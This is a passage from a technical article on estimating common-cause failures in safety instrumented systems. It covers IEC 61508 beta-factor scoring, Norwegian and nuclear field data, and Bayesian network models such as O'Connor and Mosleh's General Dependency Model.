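| Total | | 54 | 46 |

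The two columns exist because of diagnostic tests. Suppose a cooling fan fails and two channels overheat at slightly different rates, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. If a diagnostic test detects the first failure and shuts the plant down before the second channel fails, the common cause does not defeat the redundancy. Column X holds points for measures that IEC expects to work better with diagnostics, mainly those that separate the channels or make them different. Column Y holds points for the effects that diagnostics do not improve.

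For dangerous undetected failures, the score is S = X + Y. For failures that the diagnostics can detect, it is

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y,

where Z depends on how many failures the diagnostics cover and how often they run. For field devices, Z is 2 if the tests cover at least 99% of failures and run at least every two hours, and falls to zero if they run less than once a week. Logic has to meet a stricter timetable, with Z at 2 only for tests repeated within a minute and at zero after five minutes.

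The assessor then looks up β with S, or βD with S_D:

| Score | Logic | Sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| At least 120 | 0.5% | 1% |

The permitted range is therefore 0.5% to 5% for logic and 1% to 10% for field devices. The lowest values do not apply to undetected failures, because they are in the last row, which starts at a score of 120, and S cannot exceed 100 under the draft's scoring. Only S_D can reach 120, with the help of Z. For a pair of valves with every measure in place, β is 2%, so the redundancy credit cannot exceed 50. The limit for a pair of logic channels is 100.

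### A pair of valves scored

Take two identical shutdown valves in a 1oo2 group, at a plant with reasonable but unexceptional practices:

| Group | Measures in place | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate signal cables | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Different people commission and maintain each valve, with separate test methods and at different times | 3.5 | 1 |
| Complexity, design and experience | Proven techniques, familiar hardware, conservative ratings | 4.5 | 2.5 |
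| Assessment and feedback | Failure analysis and design reviews covered shared causes | 0 | 6 |
| Procedures | Written rules for tracing the cause of failures and for keeping the channels apart | 1 | 2 |
| Competence and training | Designers trained in common-cause failures | 2 | 3 |
| Environmental control | Restricted access, operation within tested conditions | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Environmental testing | Tested for all relevant influences | 10 | 10 |
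| Total | | 25.5 | 30 |

S is 55.5, so β is 5%. With the failure rate and yearly tests used in the previous section, the pair has a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose the plant trains its maintainers (5 points), staggers work on the two valves so that one is checked before work starts on the other (3 points), and analyses every field failure and feeds the results back into the design (4 points). S rises to 67.5, but β stays at 5%. If the plant instead does none of this and cannot show that the valves passed their environmental tests, S falls to 35.5, β doubles to 10%, and the PFD becomes 9.6 × 10⁻⁴.

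One question about environmental testing is therefore worth more points than all three maintenance improvements together. Having different people maintain each channel at different times, which would have removed the coupling between the failures on Eastern Flight 855, is worth 2.5 points out of 100. A real improvement will often leave beta unchanged, because the table that converts scores to beta has only four steps.

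The steps in the lookup table led to an error in the draft itself. One worked example covers a logic system with identical channels and a score of 44.5, just below the boundary at 45. The table gives a β of 5% for that score, but the example lists 2%. For the same system without useful diagnostics, S_D is also 44.5, and the example correctly lists 5%.

Diagnostics make little difference to the final result. The pressure transmitters in the 61508 Association's example detect about 62% of their dangerous failures, so Z would be 1 if the diagnostic tests ran at least every two hours. With the same X and Y as the valves, S_D would be 81 and βD would be 2% instead of 5%. But technicians repair detected failures within eight hours, so the lower βD reduces the common-cause term by only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, out of roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

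A plant can count Z only if the system shuts down in time, or if staff investigate the fault within the diagnostic test interval and then repair the channel or stop the plant. IEC notes that process plants are unlikely to be able to shut down quickly enough after a fault in the programmable electronics. A plant that keeps running gets no reduction in β for those channels.

### Where the scores come from

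When IEC wrote the annex, published ranges for β existed, but users had to choose a value within them. IEC replaced that choice with a scoring system adapted from one that R. A. Humphreys presented at a reliability conference in 1987, in *Assigning a numerical value to the beta factor common-cause evaluation*. The British firm AEA Technology refined Humphreys's system in 1996, and IEC itself added the allowance for diagnostic tests.

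The checklist makes β repeatable, because two assessors who give the same answers get the same number, but it does not ensure that the number is accurate. IEC knew of no data on hardware common-cause failures with which to calibrate the method, and states that the tables rest on engineering judgement. The four values in each column may be sensible, but they do not come from counts of failed valves.

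Many assessors do not use the questions. The 61508 Association reports that it typically sees the most conservative β values "used without proper evaluation", which for field devices means 10%. This shortcut is defensible if 10% is high for the equipment, but it removes the checklist's main practical benefit, which is to make someone consider questions such as who maintains both valves.

In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) object that the standard does not explain why one answer earns 10 points and another 0.5. Without that explanation, nobody can add a question about a new technology and score it consistently with the existing ones. They also find too few questions about human factors and none specific to programmable controllers.

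They add 33 questions to the 37 in the 2010 edition and sort all 70 into ten groups. They rate each group's support against common-cause failure as high, medium or low, which contributes 1, 5 or 10 points respectively, so the total lies between 10 and 100. β is that total, as a percentage, multiplied by a maximum value that depends on the industry's safety culture: 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. For the pressure sensors of a hypothetical overpressure protection system, they assign 56 points and assume a strong culture, which gives a β of 5.6%.

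The new arithmetic is easier to extend, but its weights are no better founded. With a poor safety culture, the same answers would give a β of 16.8% instead of 5.6%, so one broad judgement can triple the result. A group earns a "high" rating only with a perfect score, and a question that doesn't apply counts as a "yes". A single "no" among the 15 questions on separation would raise β from 5.6% to 6.0%, but several more would not raise it further. The additions are not especially modern either. Three of the six sources for the questions date from 1987, including Humphreys. The researchers planned to evaluate the method with case studies later, so it is a proposal for discussion and not yet a better estimate.

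The evidence on causes is more useful. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) brings together this proposal, a 2023 review that identified 20 distinct beta-factor models, and a 2025 comparison of the standard's defences with historical railway safety data. In the railway data, operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failure, whereas the standard emphasises defences in design. The proportions may differ in chemical plants, but the finding fits Flight 855 and suggests that the three maintenance improvements in the valve example deserved more than 12 points.

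Govardhan Rao also argues that the generic checklist often gives conservative estimates, which can lead companies to add unnecessary equipment and complexity. That may be true on average, but a method that underweights maintenance could still give optimistic estimates for a badly maintained plant with well-designed hardware.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition was close to publication in late 2026. Voting on Part 6 closed on 13 November, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development in mid-November. The second edition (IEC, 2010) remains current until the third is published.

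Annex D gains two methods for estimating β, one for redundant devices on a printed circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. Both address the complaint that the checklist reflects old technology. The 2025 draft of Part 6 also includes the binomial failure rate model. The draft keeps the scoring tables and the multipliers for groups larger than 1oo2, and it still labels the annex informative and limits it to hardware. None of the changes IEC lists for Annex D concerns maintenance or training.

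The larger change is in Part 2, where IEC (2026) lists new requirements on common-cause failures in Annex E. The 2025 draft of Part 2 marks this annex as normative (IEC, 2025). Its headings cover a method for analysing common-cause failures, how these failures spread through an architecture, and a non-exhaustive table of initiators (events that can start such failures).

If the final text keeps this structure, assessors will have to look for specific shared causes, but the method for turning those causes into a β will remain optional. An assessor who writes down a β of 10% without this analysis would no longer comply. The analysis would also list the causes and the components each can affect, which is much of what a Bayesian network needs, but it would not supply the probabilities.

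### What IEC 61511 adds

IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants and is not part of this revision. IEC (2026) still sells it as a set containing the 2016 edition of Part 1, as amended in 2017. Part 1 likewise requires the PFD calculation to account for common-cause failures and adds rules about what surrounds the SIS.

A process plant usually has several protection layers. The basic process control system keeps pressures and temperatures within their normal range, alarms prompt operators to step in, the SIS shuts the plant down, and relief valves release pressure if everything else fails. Risk assessors commonly multiply the layers' failure probabilities. As with valves, this assumes that the layers fail independently, and it underestimates the risk when they share a cause of failure.

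IEC 61511 requires designers to consider whether protection layers share causes with one another or with the event that created the danger. If a fault in a control loop raised the pressure, for example, that loop can't also count as protection against high pressure. Unless designers build the control system to the standard's requirements for an SIS, they must keep it separate enough from the SIS that a control fault does not compromise the safety function. They also may not claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10 for a control system that doesn't meet those requirements but serves as a protection layer, however well it has performed.

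The limit of 10 is a blunt rule, but it covers causes that the SIS shares with the control system. Annex D produces one β each for the sensors, the logic and the final elements within a single safety function, and none of these values accounts for such shared causes.

Even a factor of 10 can overstate the risk reduction from the control system. The 61508 Association's pressure-protection function has a PFD of 0.00129. With full credit for a control system that fails one time in ten, the probability that both layers fail is 0.000129. But if both layers read the pressure through the same tapping on the pipe, and that tapping has a 0.001 probability of being blocked, the probability of failure is about 0.0023 for the SIS alone and about 0.0011 for both layers together, so the control system reduces the risk by a factor of only about 2.

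## What beta values does field experience show?

Until 2015, most β values for oil and gas equipment rested on expert judgement and figures borrowed from the nuclear industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated β from the failure records of six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggest values from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% for the same equipment in the 2013 edition of the PDS data handbook, which supplies data for the PDS method.

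### How the study counted shared failures

The research institute SINTEF ran the study, using about 12,000 maintenance notifications covering three to four years. Staff enter these notifications in a plant's maintenance system when equipment needs attention. For each installation, the researchers spent three to five days with the plant's automation, mechanical and process staff, who helped classify every failure. The researchers used only dangerous undetected failures to estimate β.

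The reviewers counted failures as a common-cause event only if two or more components of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were found in the same test, or at about the same time in operation. The components did not have to belong to the same safety function, so two blowdown valves (which release gas from the process in an emergency) on neighbouring sections of plant could form an event even though neither was a backup for the other. If one valve failed from a cause that could have affected others but apparently hadn't, the reviewers recorded a "potential" common-cause failure and left it out of the estimates.

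Many notifications gave no cause or recorded only that the part had been replaced. *Erfaring med fellesfeil etter driftsgjennomganger* (Lundteigen, 2016), a Norwegian seminar talk by a co-author of the study, reports that the reviewers did not register a common-cause failure in doubtful cases. If anything, that rule would make the counts too low.

### Why 68 failures out of 279 do not make β 24%

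Shutdown valves supplied the most data. The reviewers found 279 dangerous undetected failures among 1,120 valves, and 68 of those failures belonged to 12 common-cause events. In the PDS method, β is the probability that when one valve fails, a particular other valve fails from the same cause. The proportion of failures that were shared, 68 of 279 or 24%, would equal β if every event disabled a whole redundant group, but it overstates β when events disable only some of the exposed valves. For example, if an event disables two of 20 exposed valves, both count as shared failures, but the chance that a particular other valve failed along with the first is only 1 in 19.

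Hauge and colleagues therefore calculated three estimates for each type of equipment. They use level transmitters as an example. Of the 54 level transmitter failures, 41 were single failures and the other 13 occurred in three events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters.

The first estimate is the simple share, 13/54, or 24%. The second treats every event as a double failure, which gives (2 × 3)/(41 + 2 × 3), or 13%. The second estimate is too low if large events matter, because it counts the event with nine failures as two failures.

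The third follows the PDS definition. If event j disables Yⱼ components in a group of n, the estimate is

β = Σ Yⱼ(Yⱼ − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ Yⱼ].

Nobody had recorded how many transmitters were exposed each time, so the researchers set n to nine, the size of the largest event. In 41 of the 54 failures, none of the other eight transmitters failed too; in nine, all eight did; and in four, one did. The average fraction of the other transmitters that also failed is (9 × 1 + 4 × 1/8)/54, or 18%.

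The estimated beta depends more on the assumed group size of nine than on which of the three formulas is used. The same failures give 8% with groups of 18 and 5% with groups of 30, which is roughly the number of level transmitters on the installation that had the fewest. Groups of nine are probably the better choice for redundant channels, which tend to sit close together, as the components in the recorded events typically did.

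| Equipment | Undetected failures | In common-cause events | Range of the three estimates | Suggested β | 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 10–24% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 13–23% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 36–52% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11–22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 16–27% | 15% | 7% |
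| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15–29% | 15% | 7% |
| Level transmitters | 54 | 13 | 13–24% | 15% | 6% |
| Pressure transmitters | 44 | 13 | 19–30% | 15% | 6% |
| Temperature and flow transmitters | 14 | 6 | 33–43% | 15% | 6% |

The researchers used their judgement to derive the suggested values from these estimates, giving most weight to the third. For shutdown valves, the third estimate was 16%, and they lowered it to 12%. In seven of the nine rows, the suggested β is no higher than the lowest of the three estimates, so the researchers did not choose the values to exaggerate common-cause failure.

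### The two valves at 12%

Raising β from 5% to 12% increases the PFD of the two-valve example from 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, which moves it from the SIL 3 range into SIL 2. The redundancy credit for the second valve falls from 16.5 to just under 8. The pair crosses the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 2 at a β of about 10.5%, slightly above the highest value Annex D can give for a field device.

Even this may be optimistic, because the example keeps its old failure rate of 2 per million hours. The 279 field failures occurred in 25.2 million valve-hours, a rate of about 11 per million hours. More than half were valves that closed too slowly. The common-cause rate βλDU is 0.24 per million hours in the example, compared with 1.3 in the field data. An assessor who combines a field β with a failure rate based on a narrower definition of failure is mixing two different populations of failures.

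### How far the numbers can be trusted

If common-cause events occur at random, the count of 12 for shutdown valves is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average between 6 and 21. Using those limits in the second estimate gives a β between about 6% and 17%. The same calculation for level transmitters, which had three events, gives 3% to 30%. These intervals cover only random variation in the count and exclude any uncertainty about group sizes or classification.

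A few large events also strongly affect the estimates. In one, 19 valves closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections. In another, the plant had 11 fail-open valves where it needed fail-closed ones. Without these two events, the simple share for shutdown valves drops from 24% to 15%.

Estimates of β for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% across installations, which in the two-valve example raises the PFD from 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.5 × 10⁻³. At one installation, every dangerous undetected failure of a fire damper was part of a common-cause event, while others had no common-cause events for some equipment. Some of this variation is chance, since 12 events over six installations average only two each. A plant also can't easily estimate its own β from its records. If each failure has a 12% chance of being shared, there is a 28% chance that none of ten failures is shared.

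The study counts systematic failures, such as wrongly specified valves and bad hydraulic connections, which IEC 61508 mostly leaves to design and management requirements. Including them may make the average overstate the future β of a plant that has fixed its faults, since a plant that has replaced its 11 wrong valves will not suffer that event again. The case for counting them is that the valves would not have worked when needed, and that Annex D counts design mistakes too. Hauge and colleagues also generally did not see identical events on different installations, which suggests that the next plant will have a different mistake.

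The estimate also depends on how close together failures must occur to count as common-cause. Five level transmitters failed when ice or hydrates formed in their impulse lines, the small pipes that connect them to the process. The reviewers left these out of the common-cause count because they happened at different times. Counting the five as one event would raise the third estimate from 18% to 22%. A narrow window is better for calculating a PFD, because two failures defeat a redundant pair only if they overlap in time.

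Counting repeat failures as separate events is harder to justify. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test, nobody established the cause, and the same six failed again two years later. The study counts this as two events. Counting only the first would lower the third estimate for dampers from 37% to 27%.

### Why the values came out high

The damper failures had typical causes. Lundteigen attributes most of the common-cause failures to systematic faults, such as design errors and mistakes in testing or calibration, and a smaller number to causes like snowfall, moisture and fittings that worked loose. Recurring failures that nobody had properly corrected added to the total.

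The reviews found that some poor practices contributed to this. When a valve closed too slowly, technicians sometimes just operated it repeatedly until it closed fast enough, then put it back in service. They often replaced failed detectors with the same type without asking why they had failed. Plant staff also did not recognise many of the multiple failures as common-cause failures, even when the same fault had appeared in several successive tests.

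The earlier values were probably too low all along, because little petroleum field data supported them. These findings do not show that equipment had become worse since 2013.

Lundteigen suggests that analysts consider more conservative values and assess each plant separately, but would prefer better technical solutions to more calculation. The second valve is still worth having at a β of 12%, though less so than people thought.

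### Checklists built from the failures

Hauge and colleagues wrote checklists for individual types of equipment to adjust the suggested β for each plant. In the checklist for shutdown valves, design has 45% of the weight, the environment 20%, and operation, maintenance and modifications 35%, based on the causes seen in the reviews. The assessor rates the defence against each listed cause, leaving out causes that do not apply, and multiplies the cause's weight by a factor: 3 for no defence, 1 for average practice, 0.5 for better than average practice, and 0.1 for a defence with a documented strong effect. The assessor then adds up the results and multiplies the suggested β by the sum.

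In the worked example the sum is 0.79, so β falls from 12% to 9.5%. That plant had no routine for adjusting its test intervals based on past failures, an item with a weight of 3%. An average routine would lower β to 8.8%. Unlike in Annex D, any single improvement changes β. The possible range of β is also much wider, up to 36% for a plant with no defences, which is close to the value for the worst installation in the study.

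Some evidence supports the weights, but the four factors are a proposed scale that nobody has calibrated against β. These factors strongly affect the result. With β at 9.5%, the two valves have a PFD of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, so completing the form has moved them back into the SIL 3 range.

### The 2021 handbook

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a new edition of the PDS data handbook, draws on about 30,000 notifications and work orders, with operational experience from 54 installations and seven operators. This is a far better basis for failure rates. However, the β values still come from the 2015 study and its 12,000 notifications, so the larger dataset does not independently confirm them.

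The new handbook gives a β of 10% for level transmitters, up from 6% in the 2013 edition but below the 15% suggested in 2015. The failure rate also rose from 1.0 to 1.9 per million hours, which brings the common-cause rate from 0.06 to 0.19 per million hours. A redundant pair of level transmitters therefore comes out about three times worse than under the 2013 edition.

Ottermo and colleagues removed ten common-cause or repeating failures from the level-transmitter records and calculated the failure rate from the remaining 57. This reasonably keeps one persistent fault from dominating the average. But β is a fraction of all failures, so analysts who multiply it by a total that excludes shared failures will underestimate the number of shared failures. With the ten restored, the rate would be about 2.2 per million hours.

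Manufacturers' failure rates create a similar mismatch. Ottermo and colleagues note that these rates often exclude systematic failures from installation and operation, and so tend to differ from what plants experience. If a β from the field is applied to a failure rate from a certificate, the resulting common-cause failure rate also tends to differ from plant experience.

### Nuclear experience

The nuclear industry has collected this kind of data for much longer. Several countries set up the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994, and it now has nine members, whose 202 reactors are about 48% of the world's total. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events in 209,430 group-years, or one event per group about every 95 years. A group is a set of similar components that do the same job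 in one system of one plant.

Most of these events would not have counted in the Norwegian study. ICDE includes cases where components were merely degraded, and it allows two inspection periods between them instead of requiring the same test. Only 173 events were complete, meaning that the whole group failed, and in another 267 at least two components failed but not all. The last column below divides the complete events by the group-years:

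| Component | All events | Complete | Partial | Complete events per 1,000 group-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 21 | 5.0 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 44 | 1.3 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 44 | 1.2 |
| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 32 | 0.9 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 26 | 0.6 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 37 | 0.3 |

Chatri and colleagues give no β values, but the rates allow a rough comparison. The pair of valves in the example would have 0.9 common-cause failures per 1,000 years with a β of 5%, and 2.1 with a β of 12%. Both rates are plausible compared with those for the nuclear valves. With the failure rate from the Norwegian records, the pair would have about 12 per 1,000 years, three times the nuclear rate for safety and relief valves, even when the nuclear rate includes partial events. The factor of three is only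 a rough guide because the equipment, the group sizes and the treatment of slow valves all differ, but it suggests that Norwegian shutdown valves had a problem with their overall failure rate as well as with β.

The two industries agree on causes. Human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects, are the main cause of complete failures in the ICDE data. In a separate analysis of 142 events selected for signs of poor safety culture, staff actions and inadequate procedures accounted for about 77%, but that selection makes the figure a poor guide to common-cause failures in general. Human actions can disable a whole group of components because the same people often apply the same procedure to each one, as happened on Flight 855.

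ICDE members are preparing guidance on calculating common-cause parameters from the database. Trial calculations for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps gave values similar to other published ones. Chatri and colleagues also warn against combining alpha factors from one source with total failure rates from another, a mistake that is also possible with β.

Some of the data sets have statistically significant inhomogeneity, which means that the groups do not share one underlying rate. Countries differ in designs, maintenance, regulators and the rules on which minor impairments a plant must report. Pooling more group-years narrows the uncertainty about the average but not the spread between plants, which matters because an assessor needs the value for one plant.

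## How does a Bayesian network represent shared causes?

A Bayesian network represents each shared cause as a node, with arrows to the channels it affects. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probability table depends on the first. The arrows cannot form a loop, because an event cannot influence its own occurrence. The analyst uses the tables to calculate how often the channels fail together.

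### Two valves and one shared cause

Take the familiar pair of shutdown valves, and suppose that the only shared cause worth modelling is a botched overhaul, in which the technicians fit the wrong seals to both. The network has one node for the overhaul, one for each valve, and an arrow from the overhaul to each valve. With invented numbers, the tables are:

| Overhaul | Probability | Valve A fails | Valve B fails |
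|---|---|---|---|
| Done properly | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Botched | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

There is no arrow between the valves. Its absence is an assumption of conditional independence: once the state of the overhaul is known, the state of one valve tells nothing more about the other. The probability of any combination is then a simple product,

P(overhaul, A, B) = P(overhaul) × P(A | overhaul) × P(B | overhaul).

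Each valve fails with probability 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0089, about the same as in the earlier sections. Both fail with probability 0.98 × 0.005² + 0.02 × 0.2² = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the probability for independent valves.

The same tables can be used to reason from an effect back to its cause. Suppose technicians find that valve A has failed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the overhaul was botched rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.0089, or 0.45. The probability that valve B has failed rises from 0.0089 to 0.093. If somebody then checks the seals and finds that they are the right ones, the probability that B has failed drops to 0.005, even though A is still broken.

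A third valve with the same table would reduce the joint failure probability by a factor of five, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, because it has a 0.8 chance of still working after a botched overhaul. This benefit depends on the valves failing independently of one another, given a botched overhaul. If instead one botched overhaul in five uses seals that fail every valve, and the other four use seals that do no harm, each valve's table is unchanged, but the pair fails with probability 0.004 and a third valve adds almost no protection. The type of seal is then a second shared cause that the "botched" node doesn't represent, so it needs its own node.

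This calculation also works for components that are not alike, without taking a geometric mean of their failure rates. In *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022), two different parts of a satellite antenna share a cause that occurs with probability 0.108. The cause raises the failure probability of one part from 0.019 to 0.187 and of the other from 0.013 to 0.143. With these values, the probability that both parts fail is 0.0031, three times what it would be if they failed independently.

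Components that share a cause can do different jobs. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which a slippery road impairs both a car's steering and the braking meant as the fallback.

### The beta-factor model as a network

The beta-factor model is itself a small Bayesian network. It has one root node with probability βp, where p is the failure probability of one valve. If the root event occurs, both valves fail with certainty. If it does not, each fails independently with a probability very close to (1 − β)p. For p = 8.8 × 10⁻³ and β = 5%, the root has a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and both valves fail with probability

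4.4 × 10⁻⁴ + (8.3 × 10⁻³)² = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴.

If the root event makes each valve fail with a probability below 1, the network represents the non-lethal shocks of the binomial failure rate model. The two approaches therefore use the same mathematics, but differ in whether the analyst names the root event and can find numbers for it.

### Time since the last proof test

The beta-factor formula gave 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the same two valves, slightly more than the network. The network's result is too low because it squares a time-averaged probability, which the beta-factor formula avoids. As a result, the network's independent term has a 4 in the denominator instead of a 3.

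The error is only 4% here because the common-cause term dominates. Fault trees that use averages as inputs have the same problem, and Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using FTA* applies the usual correction factor to each combination of failures.

In network terms, the analyst has left out a shared parent, the time since the last test. Adding it as a node with two equally likely values, the first and second half of the year, raises the coefficient of ((1 − β)λDUτ)² in the independent term from 0.25 to 0.3125. With twelve values, one for each month, the coefficient is 0.3328, close to the exact value of one third.

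A dynamic Bayesian network is a more general solution. It has one copy of the network for each time slice, such as a week, with arrows from one slice to the next. A valve that works this week fails by next week with probability λDU × 168 hours. A valve with a hidden failure stays failed until the next test. The analyst calculates the probability of system failure in each slice and averages these probabilities to get the correct PFD. Staggered tests need no special formula because the arrows that represent repair fall in different weeks for different valves.

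Cai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter uncertainty modeling of safety instrumented systems*, use dynamic Bayesian networks to determine SILs, extending a method they published in 2016. In their model, each channel has a node for its own failures, and the group shares one node for common-cause failures. Each of these nodes has one working state and four failure states, because a failure can be safe or dangerous and either detected or undetected. MooN voting rules convert the channel states into the state of the group.

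Proof tests have their own stage with a separate table. After a test, a hidden dangerous failure may be repaired, revealed but not repaired, or still hidden. The test may also damage a working channel. The failure nodes do not affect one another during a test, so a group of three channels needs only four tables of 25 entries. A Markov model of the same four nodes would have 625 states.

Cai and colleagues demonstrate the method on a high-pressure protection system for an oil platform. They repeat the calculation with randomly drawn failure rates, because a small uncertainty in the rates can move a result into a different SIL band.

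Other dynamic models add different details. Simon, Mechri and Capizzi (2019) include the duration of proof tests in *Assessment of Safety Integrity Level by simulation of Dynamic Bayesian Networks*. *Modeling for evaluation of safety instrumented systems with heterogeneous components* covers groups of dissimilar channels, and *Reliability analysis of phased-mission system with common cause failure* (2025) covers systems whose task changes between phases.

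A network can model time better without modeling shared causes better. In Cai and colleagues' rules, a common-cause failure disables every channel in the group, as Fleming assumed in 1974. The rate of these failures is an input, and the network does not represent their causes.

### Many causes at once

Naming the causes makes the network's probability tables hard to fill. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, sketched a network for two emergency diesel generators with nine possible causes, such as design errors and inadequate procedures. Each cause is either present or absent, so a generator's table needs a probability for each of 2⁹, or 512, combinations, and nobody has data for most of them.

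The usual simplification is the noisy-OR model. Each cause that is present gets its own chance qᵢ to fail the component, regardless of which others are present, and a "leak" probability l covers everything the analyst has not listed:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − l) × ∏(1 − qᵢ), multiplied over the causes present.

The table now needs ten numbers instead of 512, but it can no longer represent causes that reinforce one another, as a weak design and a careless overhaul might.

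Kelly and colleagues wanted to use the network for event assessment, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how dangerous a past failure was. If poor maintenance disabled one generator, inspectors need the probability that it would have disabled the other too. An alpha-factor model cannot give this, because its parameters average over all causes. In the network, the analyst sets the first generator to "failed" and the relevant cause to "present", and reads off the new probability that the second fails. The two generators need not fail in the same way, since poor maintenance might break an exhaust valve in one and something else in the other.

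Kelly and colleagues stress that their numbers are only illustrative, but the numbers show how a detailed network can underestimate common-cause failure. Each generator fails with probability 0.0051, of which the leak accounts for 0.0049. The nine named causes have fragilities of at most 0.0044. If the first generator fails for an unknown reason, the second generator's failure probability rises only to about 0.0052. That is equivalent to a β of about 0.01%, roughly a thousandth of the values from Norwegian field data. A network with nine shared causes can therefore give a much lower probability of common-cause failure than a single β, so anyone reviewing one should calculate the β it implies.

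Whether a leak represents shared causes depends on where it is attached. Kelly and colleagues attach a separate leak to each generator, so unlisted causes affect the generators independently. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) attaches one leak to a whole system, a programmable controller. This leak has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and represents unknown common causes that make the controller fail even when all its listed parts work. It serves the same purpose as β and is just as hard to estimate.

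### The General Dependency Model

O'Connor and Mosleh's General Dependency Model separates three things that β combines. For each cause, it has three parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause condition probability, Q_E | The probability that the condition is present at a component | Better training and quality assurance |
| Fragility, p | The probability that the component fails if the condition is present | Sturdier design and materials |
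| Coupling strength, η | The probability that a condition at one component also reaches the others that share it | Separate rooms or maintenance teams |

O'Connor and Mosleh use the example of an inexperienced technician who makes a mistake on one generator before moving on to a second. The shared technician couples the generators, and η is the probability that the technician repeats the mistake on the second one. Even if the technician repeats it, the second generator might survive, depending on p.

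A component's failure probability from one cause is

Q_t = pQ_E,

and adding this up over all the causes gives its total failure probability. The model then splits Q_E into two mutually exclusive parts:

- a common condition, present at both components at once, with probability ηQ_E;
- an independent condition, present at only the one component, with probability (1 − η)Q_E.

Ignoring coincidences, both components fail when the common condition occurs and neither survives it, so the probability is ηQ_E × p². Dividing by pQ_E gives the probability that the second component fails from the shared cause, given that the first has failed: pη. O'Connor and Mosleh equate this with α₂, the fraction of failure events from this cause that disabled both components of a pair:

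pη = α₂.

This product is in effect a β for one cause, so a β from other plants remains valid after an improvement only if the improvement leaves the product unchanged. If better training halves Q_E, failures of one component and of both components halve together, so β stays the same and an assessor can keep it fixed. If separate teams halve η, the rate of single failures stays the same but β halves. If sturdier components halve p, both the failure rate of each component and β halve, so joint failures fall to a quarter.

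### The parameter that the data leave open

Failure records give two quantities for each cause, Q_t and α₂, but the model has three unknowns. The records are therefore not enough to distinguish a frequent condition that seldom causes failures from a rare one that causes every component it reaches to fail.

O'Connor and Mosleh's companion paper on partial alpha factors has suitable example data. O'Connor and Mosleh assume there that maintenance errors cause 35% of pump failures, which gives a Q_t of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, with an α₂ of 0.03. All of the following combinations fit:

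| η | p | Q_E | Two pumps fail together | Three pumps fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0024 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.0007 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last two columns include only the common condition, and the last applies if that condition affects all three pumps. The choice makes no difference for two pumps but changes the result for three by a factor of 33. The parametric models differed in the same way when a third valve was added.

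O'Connor and Mosleh suggest several ways to estimate the third parameter, depending on the cause. If components share a faulty written procedure, the fault probably affects them all, so η = 1 is a fair assumption. Sensors can sometimes measure how often a room gets too hot, which gives Q_E directly. For human error, analysts can use human reliability models. Otherwise, they can use records of larger groups or engineering judgement.

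They also propose that when unlike components, such as a pump and a generator, share a cause, the probability of the common condition, ηQ_E, must be the same for both. With the companion paper's data on environmental causes, this constraint implies that the pumps are about 1.8 times as fragile as the generators, but it does not determine how fragile either is.

The records are also limited because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's categories do not make clear which causes can spread through which coupling factors. O'Connor's dissertation, *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Dependent Failures*, proposes new categories to link causes to coupling factors.

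### One failed pump

O'Connor and Mosleh demonstrate the model on a cooling system with two trains, either of which supplies enough water. In the first, generator 1 powers pump 1. In the second, generator 2 powers pumps 2 and 3, and either pump is sufficient. A generator fails with probability 0.006 and a pump with probability 0.00204. The components share three possible sources of trouble:

| Component | Installation procedure | Maintenance | Location |
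|---|---|---|---|
| Generators 1 and 2 | Generator | Team X | Room Y |
| Pump 1 | Pump, version 1.1 | Team X | Room Y |
| Pump 2 | Pump, version 2.8 | Team X | Room Y |
| Pump 3 | Pump, version 1.1 | Team Y | Room X |

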